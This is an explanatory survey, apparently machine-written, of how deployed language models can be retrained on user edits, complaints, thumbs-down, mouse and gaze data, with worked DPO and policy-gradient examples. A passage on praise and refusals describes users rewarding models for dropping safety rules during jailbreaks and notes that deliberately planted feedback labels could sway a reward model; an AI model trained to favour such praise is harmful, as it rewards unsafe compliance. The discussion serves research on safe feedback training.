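# User edits and critiques as training signals for online updating of language models

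## How a deployed model can learn from its users

Learning after deployment means retraining a language model on its users' reactions to its responses. Users rewrite responses, complain about them, reject them or press a thumbs-down button, and the model can also judge its own output. Any of these can become training data once a person or a program decides what it implies about the response. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, argues that this decision is harder than the training itself, because a model that trains on a wrongly accepted response learns to repeat the failure.

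The field uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, an action is a whole response, so its policy π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y in context x. Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities.

### One email, four signals

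A user asks the assistant in an email program to "tell Maya that Thursday's meeting moves to 3". The assistant drafts four sentences, starting with a hope that Maya is well and ending with an offer to answer questions. Several things can happen next, alone or together.

A user may cut an assistant's draft to "Hi Maya, Thursday's meeting is now at 3" and send it. This *user edit* provides a finished text that the user was willing to send. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies such assistants and represents each record as a context x, a draft y and an edited version y′. The context can include the request, the existing document and the user's calendar. If the user sends the draft unchanged, y′ equals y. Each record contains three possible labels: a text to imitate, a comparison between the two versions and an *edit cost*, which measures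 how much the user changed.

The user may instead type "too formal". A *user critique* like this gives a direction but no replacement text, and it is unclear how widely it applies, since the user might dislike formality everywhere or only with Maya. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) focuses on how one remark can imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or justify no lasting change.

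A thumbs-down has only *polarity*. It shows that the user didn't want the draft, but not whether the problem was the tone, the length or the meeting time. The program can also prompt the model to review its own draft, and the model might write that the opening sentence adds nothing, or rate the draft 4 out of 10. This *self-critique* is available for every draft, but it adds no information about what this user wanted.

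While the complaint stays in the conversation, the next draft will probably be less formal without any retraining, because language models adapt to what is in their context. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback leaves the context, so tomorrow's email to Maya will be formal again. Users could write their preferences into a standing instruction, but Misra and colleagues note that people may not list all their preferences, or even be aware of them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the model's ability to adapt in context as a training signal, and needs only the conversation, the response and the user's next message.

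### The update loop

In the full loop, developers serve a version of the model, record what users do with its responses, turn the records into labels, update the weights, test the result and deploy it. Suppose version 12 wrote the email to Maya. The *deployment log* stores the context, the draft and the user's shorter text. A labelling step, such as a fixed rule or another model, marks the shorter text as better. Training on such labels turns version 12 into a candidate version 13, which developers test before releasing it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes such tests at Cursor, a code editor company, where the whole cycle takes about five hours.

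In *online updating*, users react to the deployed model's drafts, and those reactions train the next version. Unlike a model trained on a fixed dataset, the model therefore influences its own future training data, so a labelling mistake can grow from one round to the next.

Developers differ in how often they update a deployed model. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, updated a translation model after every sentence that a translator corrected, before it translated the next one. Updating in periodic batches instead leaves time to test each update before the model is used again. In Kongsilp's experiments, small models attempted 30 simulated tasks a day, trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and were tested periodically on tasks they never trained on.

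In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained a translation model for eBay in a single round, using feedback that users had given to an earlier system. They explain that companies like this approach because they can test a new model before release and avoid showing customers worse translations. But the old logs contain no feedback on the new model, so its own mistakes stay uncorrected until someone collects more.

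### Training on the edited text and on the pair

Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on the labelled data. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on edited emails uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, n for the number of edited emails, x_i for the i-th context and y′_i for the user's final text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the text becomes more probable.

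The original draft does not appear in this formula. If an impatient user fixed only the worst sentence, SFT still trains the model to produce the sentences the user left unchanged. Misra and colleagues cite such partial edits as a reason to learn from comparing the draft with the edited version instead.

A *preference pair* keeps the draft. It records that in context x one text, y⁺, is better than another, y⁻; for Maya's email, y⁺ is the edited version and y⁻ the draft. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains on such pairs with the loss

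$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - h_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\,]\bigr), \qquad h_\theta(x, y) = \log \Bigl( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \Big/ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \Bigr)$$

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this round of training. The quantity h is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's current probability to its probability under the reference model. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the text's probability. The positive number β scales the difference, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

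Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the edited email and −1 for the draft. The model now gives the edited email about 7.4 times its reference probability, and the draft about 0.37 times. The log-ratios differ by 3, so the margin is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the modelled probability that a person would prefer the edited email is σ(0.3) = 0.574. The loss is −log 0.574, or 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so this probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

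The next training step raises the log-probability of the edited email and lowers that of the draft, with a weight proportional to 1 − 0.574 = 0.426. The weight shrinks as the model gets better at ranking the edited email above the draft. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without this weighting.

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin of 0.3, although the edited email would then be less probable than before training. Misra and colleagues mention that researchers often add the SFT loss to the preference loss. The SFT loss depends on the probability of the edited text itself.

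### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

A thumbs-down supplies no better text to pair with the draft. Developers can turn it into a number, a *reward*, and train by *policy gradient*. The model produces responses, each response earns a reward, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

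where 𝔼 is an average over contexts from a dataset D and over the model's own responses, and the *advantage* A is the reward of a response relative to other responses in the same context. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point to two differences from SFT: the model itself wrote the text, and the weight A can be negative.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified reward for code suggestions: 0.75 if the programmer accepts, −0.25 if the programmer rejects, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises expected reward therefore makes a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%.

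Where responses have no reaction attached, a *reward model* can supply the number. It is a second model that learns from preference pairs to score any response r(x, y), on the assumption that a person prefers y⁺ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The scores are accurate only for texts similar to those in the reward model's training data, so developers commonly maximise the reward minus a penalty for drift:

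$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence is the log-ratio from DPO, averaged over the model's own responses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty has become less common as developers moved to training reasoning models on checkable answers. User approval can't be checked in that way, so the original case for the penalty still applies.

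Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this same objective. The objective's best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the context and cancels in a comparison of two responses. DPO therefore fits a reward model implicitly. The value of β also sets how far the model must move. To reach a modelled preference of 0.9 for Maya's email, the two log-ratios must differ by about 22 at β = 0.1 and by 2.2 at β = 1.

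### On-policy and off-policy data

*On-policy data* are responses from the model version that developers are currently training. All other data are *off-policy*. Version 12's draft is on-policy while developers train version 12 and becomes off-policy when they move on to version 13. The edited email was never fully on-policy, because a person wrote part of it.

Policy gradient needs on-policy data because its formula averages over the current model's responses. Developers can reuse slightly stale data by weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Lambert explains that PPO, a widely used algorithm, stops rewarding further change once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1.

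Fresh data also seem to protect what a model could already do. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion parameters on maths, science and tool use. At similar performance on the new task, SFT damaged the model's unrelated abilities more than reinforcement learning did. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted the damage well in a toy problem (R² of 0.96) and fairly well in language models (0.71). In the toy problem, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its labels were constructed to reach full accuracy with the least possible divergence. Divergence therefore looks like the cause, and on-policy training is one way to limit it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT on text from the initial model alone was not enough to limit forgetting, but regenerating the text at every pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.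 Periodic batches may thus be fresh enough, even though they are not fully on-policy.

Evidence is mixed on whether DPO works better with a model's own outputs. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs from a different model and gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline, far less than with EuroLLM's own outputs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the better choice depends on the model. One round of training on pairs of its own responses (on-policy pairs) raised Llama-3's win rate on a standard benchmark by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for off-policy pairs. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from off-policy pairs, and Phi-2 got slightly worse on its own data. After one off-policy round, however, Zephyr gained far more from its own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied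 text and later benefits from high-quality text. User edits might therefore help most where the model is still weak at the task, although the labels in these experiments came from a preference model rather than from user edits.

### The history before 2024

Translators were an early source of such data, because correcting machine output was already part of their job. Karimova and colleagues cite work from as early as 2004 on feeding corrections back into translation systems. In their study, 29 translation students corrected patent translations from English into German. When the model updated after each sentence, the editing rate fell from about 35% to 30%, and keystrokes and clicks fell from 73 to 61 per sentence. Editing time did not fall significantly, and the students saved far more time through practice over the five days. *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors*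 (2019) extended the same sentence-by-sentence procedure to professionals.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that learned from its own conversations. The bot estimated from the conversation whether its partner was satisfied. If the partner seemed satisfied, the bot kept the partner's reply as an example to imitate. Otherwise, it asked what it should have said and learned to predict the answer. On a test of picking the right reply out of 20, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7% for a bot with 20,000 human-to-human examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% for one with 131,000. Retraining halfway through collecting feedback added 0.4 points, a small, early sign that fresh feedback helps. Training the bot to imitate its own apparently successful replies made it worse. The users were crowdworkers instructed to chat.

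Preference training with paid annotators became the dominant approach. Lambert traces it from a 2017 study in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games, through language-model experiments in 2019, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Developers trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons of responses, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In 2023, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) made the separate reward model optional by training the language model directly on the comparisons.

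### Users are not annotators

A paid annotator works through other people's prompts, typically comparing two responses, and someone checks the quality of the work. A user who asks a model to write an email sees one draft and needs to send it. Misra and colleagues argue that users' edits are reasonably trustworthy because users have a stake in the result. That stake also means that they stop editing once the email is good enough. Hancock and colleagues observed that scores and templates, which paid annotators may accept, impose unnatural work on unpaid users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, add that user feedback arises during a task, changes as people's goals change, and ranges from detailed corrections to attempts to break the model's safety rules.

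The eBay study by Kreutzer and colleagues shows how much the form of feedback can matter. Shoppers had rated translated product titles from one to five stars, and half of the titles had five. On a sample of 1,000 titles, the shoppers' average ratings did not correlate with those of three bilingual experts (−0.05). The task itself may partly explain this, since the experts hardly agreed with one another, and shoppers may have been rating the product or its picture. Training on the star ratings did not significantly improve the translations. Training on clicks did, using the overlap between a shopper's Spanish query and the translated title they clicked as the signal. These shoppers were looking for a product, not grading a translation. The shortened text in the email example is closer to these clicks than the thumbs-down is, which is more like a star rating.

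## Finding usable feedback in conversation logs

Few users press a feedback button, but many react in their next message. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. To use reactions like these, developers have to find them in the conversation text and decide which ones to train on.

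### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort reactions into five kinds, using a taxonomy from their earlier work. Suppose the assistant's email to Maya gives the wrong time for the meeting. The user might reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "I wanted a note to Maya with the new time" |
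| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, it's at 3, not 2" |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That time is wrong" |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the time?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |

The first four kinds are negative feedback. A correction contains the right answer, while a comment like "that time is wrong" only points out the error. This difference matters for methods that train on the wording of critiques.

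The boundaries between feedback categories are loose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define asking for clarification as expressing doubt or asking the assistant to check its answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopt the same taxonomy but describe this category as a request for information that the response left out. A message can also fit two categories, such as one user's "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". When negative categories overlap, Liu and colleagues prioritize corrections because these contain the most information.

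It can also be hard to tell feedback from a new request. "Now write to Tom" is clearly a new request, but "Add the room number" might mean that the draft was incomplete or that the user has just thought of something else.

### How often users react

Most estimates come from two public collections. WildChat holds over a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website for comparing models, so many of its users were testing models rather than working on a task of their own. Both collections contain conversations with older models, and people may react differently to better ones.

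Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refines the request or comments on the response, made up 26.51% of all messages. Plain repeats made up 4.77% and praise 1.25%. The rest were first requests (27.07%) and new requests (40.40%). Re-attempts with feedback, plain repeats and praise together made up about 45% of the messages that weren't first requests.

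*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower figure for the same collection. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b classified 17% of 10,000 sampled follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. Liu and colleagues reported a much higher figure. They labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations and counted feedback in 165 of the 179. In the 74 LMSYS conversations they labelled the same way, the share of messages containing feedback rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards.

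Estimates of the share of follow-up messages in WildChat that contain feedback range from 18% to 92%. The gap is partly due to definitions, since Jin and colleagues count an added detail as feedback, while Peng and colleagues count only explicit approval or disapproval. It is also partly due to sampling. Long conversations contain more feedback, and at least 29 of the 34 conversations in the highest estimate had four or more user messages, while the average WildChat conversation has 2.54 turns. Jin and colleagues found that re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages after the fifth turn, likely because users who get what they want stop, while the others keep trying. A random sample of feedback messages will therefore contain many complaints from a few difficult conversations.

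### Detecting feedback automatically

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so developers use language models to find the feedback in them. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whole conversations and a few worked examples, asked it to label each follow-up message, and compared its labels with their own. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% did contain feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of all the messages that contained feedback (its recall). Out of 100 follow-up messages, the model would flag about 39, 15 of them wrongly, and miss another 43 that contained feedback. When it had to choose among six labels (the five kinds of feedback, or none), it was right 49% of the time.

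By the same counts, 67% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been slightly more precise than using the detector. The scores are also hard to reconcile, because the detector's accuracy was 41.6% when it only had to separate feedback from no feedback, lower than with six labels, and merging categories can only raise accuracy. The figures are good evidence that this detector was poor, but they aren't exact error rates. People don't fully agree on the labels either. Two of the researchers labelled the same 54 or so conversations, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60 with six labels and 0.70 with two, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

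Peng and colleagues built a more cautious detector, which uses gpt-oss-120b to rate each reaction on a five-level scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction and chooses neutral unless the evidence is strong. They manually checked 200 messages and judged the positive and negative labels highly accurate, but they give no recall figure. Because this caution leaves few positive examples, they relabel a neutral message as positive if the user was positive within two turns of it on a similar topic. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive set by 29%, but they tested the assumption behind this relabelling on only 20 cases, of which 18 supported it. They discard the remaining neutral messages, which leaves about 186,000 labelled responses.

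Hong and colleagues use fixed rules to find possible feedback, then have a language model check each match. One rule marks a response as skimmed if the next message arrives within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the response. For a response of 100 characters, the limit is 15 seconds. Other rules search for complaint phrases and for messages that closely resemble the previous request.

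All these detectors depend on users showing their dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detection when users may not have shown it. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them, and tried to identify the messages that followed those responses. A random ranking has an average precision of 17.8% on this task. The best detectors reached about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%. A small model that saw only the assistant's response, not the user's reaction, scored 32%. Users' next messages often seem to show little of their dissatisfaction.

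Context helped some detectors and hurt others. GPT-5.1 fell to about 20% when the preceding response was added to its input, apparently because it sometimes classified a change of topic as dissatisfaction. Another detector, which looks for unusual messages, rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it compared each message with the same user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then replied "SHORTER", which is easier to recognise as a complaint next to the longer request. The dataset has only 824 messages, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

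### Users who say nothing

Even a perfect detector can find only the feedback that users give, and users often give none when a model fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to look for failures in 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those cases the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Many of the conversations consist of a single request and response, which leaves no room for a complaint. In longer conversations, the user gave no overt sign in about 50% of failures.

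Users often accept wrong answers that the model gives confidently. Their feedback can't correct these errors because they don't know about them. A model that trains only on complaints would learn most about faults users can recognise, such as a wrong meeting time, and little about false claims in subjects they don't know well.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single requests to newer models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible. This is weak evidence about current users, because no user saw the new responses or had a chance to object.

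Treating a user's silence as either approval or disapproval would be a mistake. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with a response but doesn't copy it. Copying suggests that a response was useful, but a log of copying contains no reliable negative examples. Developers could ask another model to judge the responses that drew no reaction, but general-purpose models rate responses too favourably. Hong and colleagues tested 26 of them on 1,000 responses that users had liked and 1,000 that users had disliked. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate overall, recognised 89.1% of the liked responses but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. A detector they trained on user feedback recognised 72.4% of the disliked responses.

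There is less evidence about which users react. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark built from the logs of a Chinese assistant, classifies users as silent, light, critical, lenient or expressive, based on their likes and dislikes over 30 days. Silent and light users dominate the benchmark, even though the researchers reserved a minimum share of 10% for lenient and expressive users. Jin and colleagues likewise observed that some WildChat users give little feedback while others show clear and consistent habits.

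A small group of vocal users can supply much of the training data. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and consistently got better reward models from the one that drew on ten times as many users. Limiting how many examples any one user contributes is a simple precaution.

In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of conversations ended right after the assistant responded badly to the complaint. The logs of these conversations show that the user was unhappy twice, but not what would have helped.

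### Praise for compliance and complaints about refusals

Praise appears in only about 1% of messages, which is too rare to balance the complaints, and some of it rewards the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of requests that led to praise, requests that led to complaints and random requests, using 1,000 of each from each collection. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Reading the messages, the researchers found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules (a *jailbreak*) and used praise as encouragement. In WildChat, however, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for quality than random ones. Developers who train on praise still need to check what the user asked for.

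Complaints have the opposite problem, because users also object when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of their dataset. When they trained a reward model without the corrections, its accuracy at preferring a refusal when the request was harmful fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. On harmless requests, however, the reward model correctly preferred a helpful answer 97.0% of the time without the corrections and 72.0% with them. Correcting a few hundred labels thus turned a reward model that undervalued refusals into one that sometimes overvalued them. This suggests that a user who supplied such labels on purpose might also have a large effect.

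Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group that Liu and colleagues sampled from these logs, and they were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Most complaints are therefore about ordinary failures, and the filtering can focus on a small set of sensitive conversations.

### Separating taste from fault

Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a clear, sincere correction can still be a bad general lesson. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. If the model trained on that complaint, it might give other people who ask for pasta vegan recipes that they didn't want.

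Their filter uses Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each piece of feedback, read alongside its conversation, is "relevant to improve the response to another user asking the same question". Feedback counts as relevant if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or crucial missing information. It is irrelevant if it is purely subjective or depends on the user's own circumstances, so that applying it might make the response worse for others. About half of the feedback passed. A human annotator checked 165 of the judgments, found 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and didn't know the subject well enough to assess the remaining 6.7%.

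The meeting-time correction should pass this filter if the user's request contained the right time. "Too formal" should fail, although it could still help personalise that user's emails.

Complaints about length are harder to classify. The filter's instructions list "Make it shorter" as an example of irrelevant feedback, and some evidence supports treating length as a matter of taste. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36.0% preferred concise responses, 49.9% preferred expansive ones and the rest had no clear preference. But verbosity was the most common failure among disliked responses in *UXBench*. If most people who ask a certain question find the answer too long, its length is a general fault, and a filter that considers each complaint separately can't detect this. Developers would have to count how many users make the same complaint about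 responses to similar requests before discarding it.

### Mouse movement and gaze

Users can give feedback without writing a message. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read. They recruited 83 online workers, kept 59 after quality checks, and collected 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks. Each worker chose a topic, asked a model at least three questions about it, and either compared two responses side by side or rated one at a time. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

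The researchers extracted features from these recordings, such as reading time and the furthest character reached, and trained a classifier to predict which of two responses the worker preferred. With mouse and gaze features, accuracy was 64%. Reward models that saw only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The workers were reading about unfamiliar topics, and the responses came from capable models, so there were few obvious errors to judge by.

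That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the examples on which they later tested the classifier. Before this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still higher than with text alone.

The mouse was more useful than the webcam. Mouse features without gaze gave 62.7%, compared with 60.9% for gaze without the mouse. People have to scroll through a long response, so the mouse follows their eyes, but with a short response it may not move at all. Chang and colleagues also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another language model scored their responses on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.35 points with mouse features, 0.19 with both mouse and gaze features, and 0.12 with the text-only reward model.

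Reading behaviour shows at most which response someone liked, not why. Someone may spend a long time on a response because it is interesting or confusing. The method also needs new recordings for every new response, since the classifier can't score a text that nobody has read.

### Consent and privacy

The workers in this study consented to the recording, an ethics board approved it, and the researchers stored no video and anonymised the workers. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent. Companies would be more tempted to track the mouse, because it works better than the webcam and needs no extra hardware.

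Conversation text is sensitive because users may mention their health, their employer or other people. For both benchmarks from the Chinese assistant, users had joined an opt-in programme and authorised the use of their logs. For *UXBench Pro*, the researchers removed user identifiers, scanned the text for twelve kinds of personal information, such as phone numbers and addresses, and had a locally hosted model rewrite every query to remove remaining personal details. Human reviewers then checked the result. Rewriting is safer than deleting names, but it makes the logs less useful for learning from feedback, because the exact wording of a complaint is part of the signal.

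Correcting for differences in which users give feedback can require additional personal data. The same benchmark gives each user a profile covering age group, device type, region, education and feedback habits. Hong and colleagues keep these categories coarse, warn that they may encode social biases, and restrict the released data to evaluation, not training.

Asking for consent also changes whose feedback a developer gets. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access. People with confidential work or private problems are probably less likely to accept such terms, which would leave fewer of their complaints in the training data.

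## Turning user edits into training labels

An edit needs less interpretation than a complaint before developers can train a model on it, because the log already contains both the draft and a version the user preferred. The resulting labels can still be misleading when users fix only part of a draft, keep its phrasing out of convenience, or add facts that were unavailable to the model.

### Three labels from one edit

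Suppose the draft to Maya is 40 tokens long. The user deletes the 10-token opening sentence about hoping she is well and sends the rest. For SFT, the label is the 30-token text that the user sent. For DPO, it is a pair in which that text beats the draft. For reinforcement learning, it is the edit cost. Misra and colleagues compute this cost from the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divide the distance by the length of the draft:

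$$\Delta(y, y') = \frac{d(y, y')}{|y|} = \frac{10}{40} = 0.25$$

The cost can exceed 1 if the user's version is longer than the draft. Other reactions to the same draft would give these labels:

| What the user does | Target text | Preference pair | Edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the opening sentence | The 30-token version | 30-token version over draft | 0.25 |
| Corrects the meeting time from 2 to 3 | The corrected draft | Corrected draft over draft | 0.025 |
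| Sends the draft unchanged | The draft | None | 0 |

Reinforcement learning needs a cost for every response the model generates, but the log only has costs for drafts that users saw. Misra and colleagues therefore propose fitting a cost model to the log and using it like a reward model, with the same penalty for drift. Their more cautious theoretical version uses the highest cost predicted by any cost model consistent with the data, but they say computing that maximum is generally impractical.

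Real human edits have been used both as target texts and as preference pairs. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, used corrections of machine translations to train a language model. They argue that an edit is a more reliable preference than an annotator's choice between two plausible translations, because the editor wrote the new text to improve on the old one. The edited text is always the preferred one in its pair, which is a problem for DPO because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two texts' log-ratios widens. Berger and colleagues used a related loss that is lowest at a fixed gap of 1/(2β), which is 5 at their setting of β = 0.1.

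For translation into Russian, training on preference pairs alone raised an automatic quality score from 65.1 to 72.9 out of 100. SFT on the edited texts raised it to 93.6, and SFT followed by a loss that combined both labels raised it to 94.8. The untrained model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the English source text. SFT could fix this directly, whereas a preference loss depends only on the difference between two texts and can leave both improbable. The editors had also left 56.7% of the Russian drafts unchanged, and those drafts provide no pairs. For German, the untrained model was already competent, and the editors had left only 6.4% of the drafts unchanged. There, pairs alone did slightly better than SFT (97.2 against 97.0), and SFT followed by the combined loss again did best (97.6).

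### When an edit counts as a preference

Misra and colleagues prove that the usual mathematics of preferences applies to user edits if users satisfy what they call the *balance equation*. This isn't obvious, because annotators usually compare two responses from the same model, while an edit log pairs a model's response with a person's revision of it.

Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′ in context x, and let c(x, y) be the draft's expected edit cost, averaged over everything users might do with it. The ideal policy π* minimises the expected cost plus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. As with rewards, it has a simple form: π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(−c(x, y)/β). The balance equation is

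$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write a short email to Maya as a long one, users must be four times as likely to turn the long email into the short one as to do the reverse.

The pair (y, y′) can enter the log in two ways. Either the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the model wrote y′ and the user changed it to y. The probability that y′ was the user's version is therefore

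$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')}$$

The balance equation allows π*(y′ | x) to replace q(y′ | x, y), and π*(y | x) to replace q(y | x, y′). After substituting the formula for π*, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x, y) - c(x, y')}{\beta}\right)$$

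This is the Bradley–Terry model with the negative of expected cost as the reward. If the long email has an expected cost of 0.25, the short one has an expected cost of 0.05, and β is 0.1, the probability that the short email is the user's version is σ(2), or about 0.88.

The assumption is demanding because if users sometimes change y into y′, the equation requires them to sometimes change y′ into y as well. This follows from the ideal policy giving some probability to every text that the reference model might write. But people who delete pleasantries from emails rarely add them to emails that lack them. Misra and colleagues construct one example that satisfies the equation, and it has a single context and penalizes every change equally, however large. The proof gives a reason to expect DPO to work on edits, but real users will satisfy its conditions only roughly.

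### How much one round of edits can teach

The theory also needs users to reach the ideal text some of the time. Misra and colleagues assume that, whatever the draft, the user turns it into the ideal text with a probability of at least γ. They measure how far a policy is from ideal by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never write the same text. Their *contraction lemma* is

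$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}} \le (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert_{\text{TV}}$$

where q∘π gives the probabilities of the texts that remain after users have edited the policy's drafts. If γ is 0.3 and the policy starts at a distance of 0.8, the edited texts are at a distance of at most 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If developers then trained a new model to match those edited texts perfectly, and users edited its drafts in the same way, the distance would fall to at most 0.39. The guarantee would drop below 0.05 after eight ideal rounds. With hasty users and a γ of 0.05, the first round would only guarantee 0.76, and getting below 0.05 would take 55 rounds.

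The proof compares how users would edit the model's drafts with how they would edit drafts from the ideal policy. Under the balance equation, editing drafts from the ideal policy leaves their overall distribution unchanged. Users also turn at least a fraction γ of the drafts from either policy into the same ideal text, so the two sets of edited texts can differ only in the remaining 1 − γ.

Real rounds fall short of this because a model learns from a limited sample. Misra and colleagues analyse an algorithm that repeats SFT on fresh edits, increasing the number of edits by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)² each round. With γ = 0.3, each round needs roughly twice as many edits as the last. The total excess cost then grows roughly as the square root of the number of drafts, so the average excess per draft shrinks towards zero.

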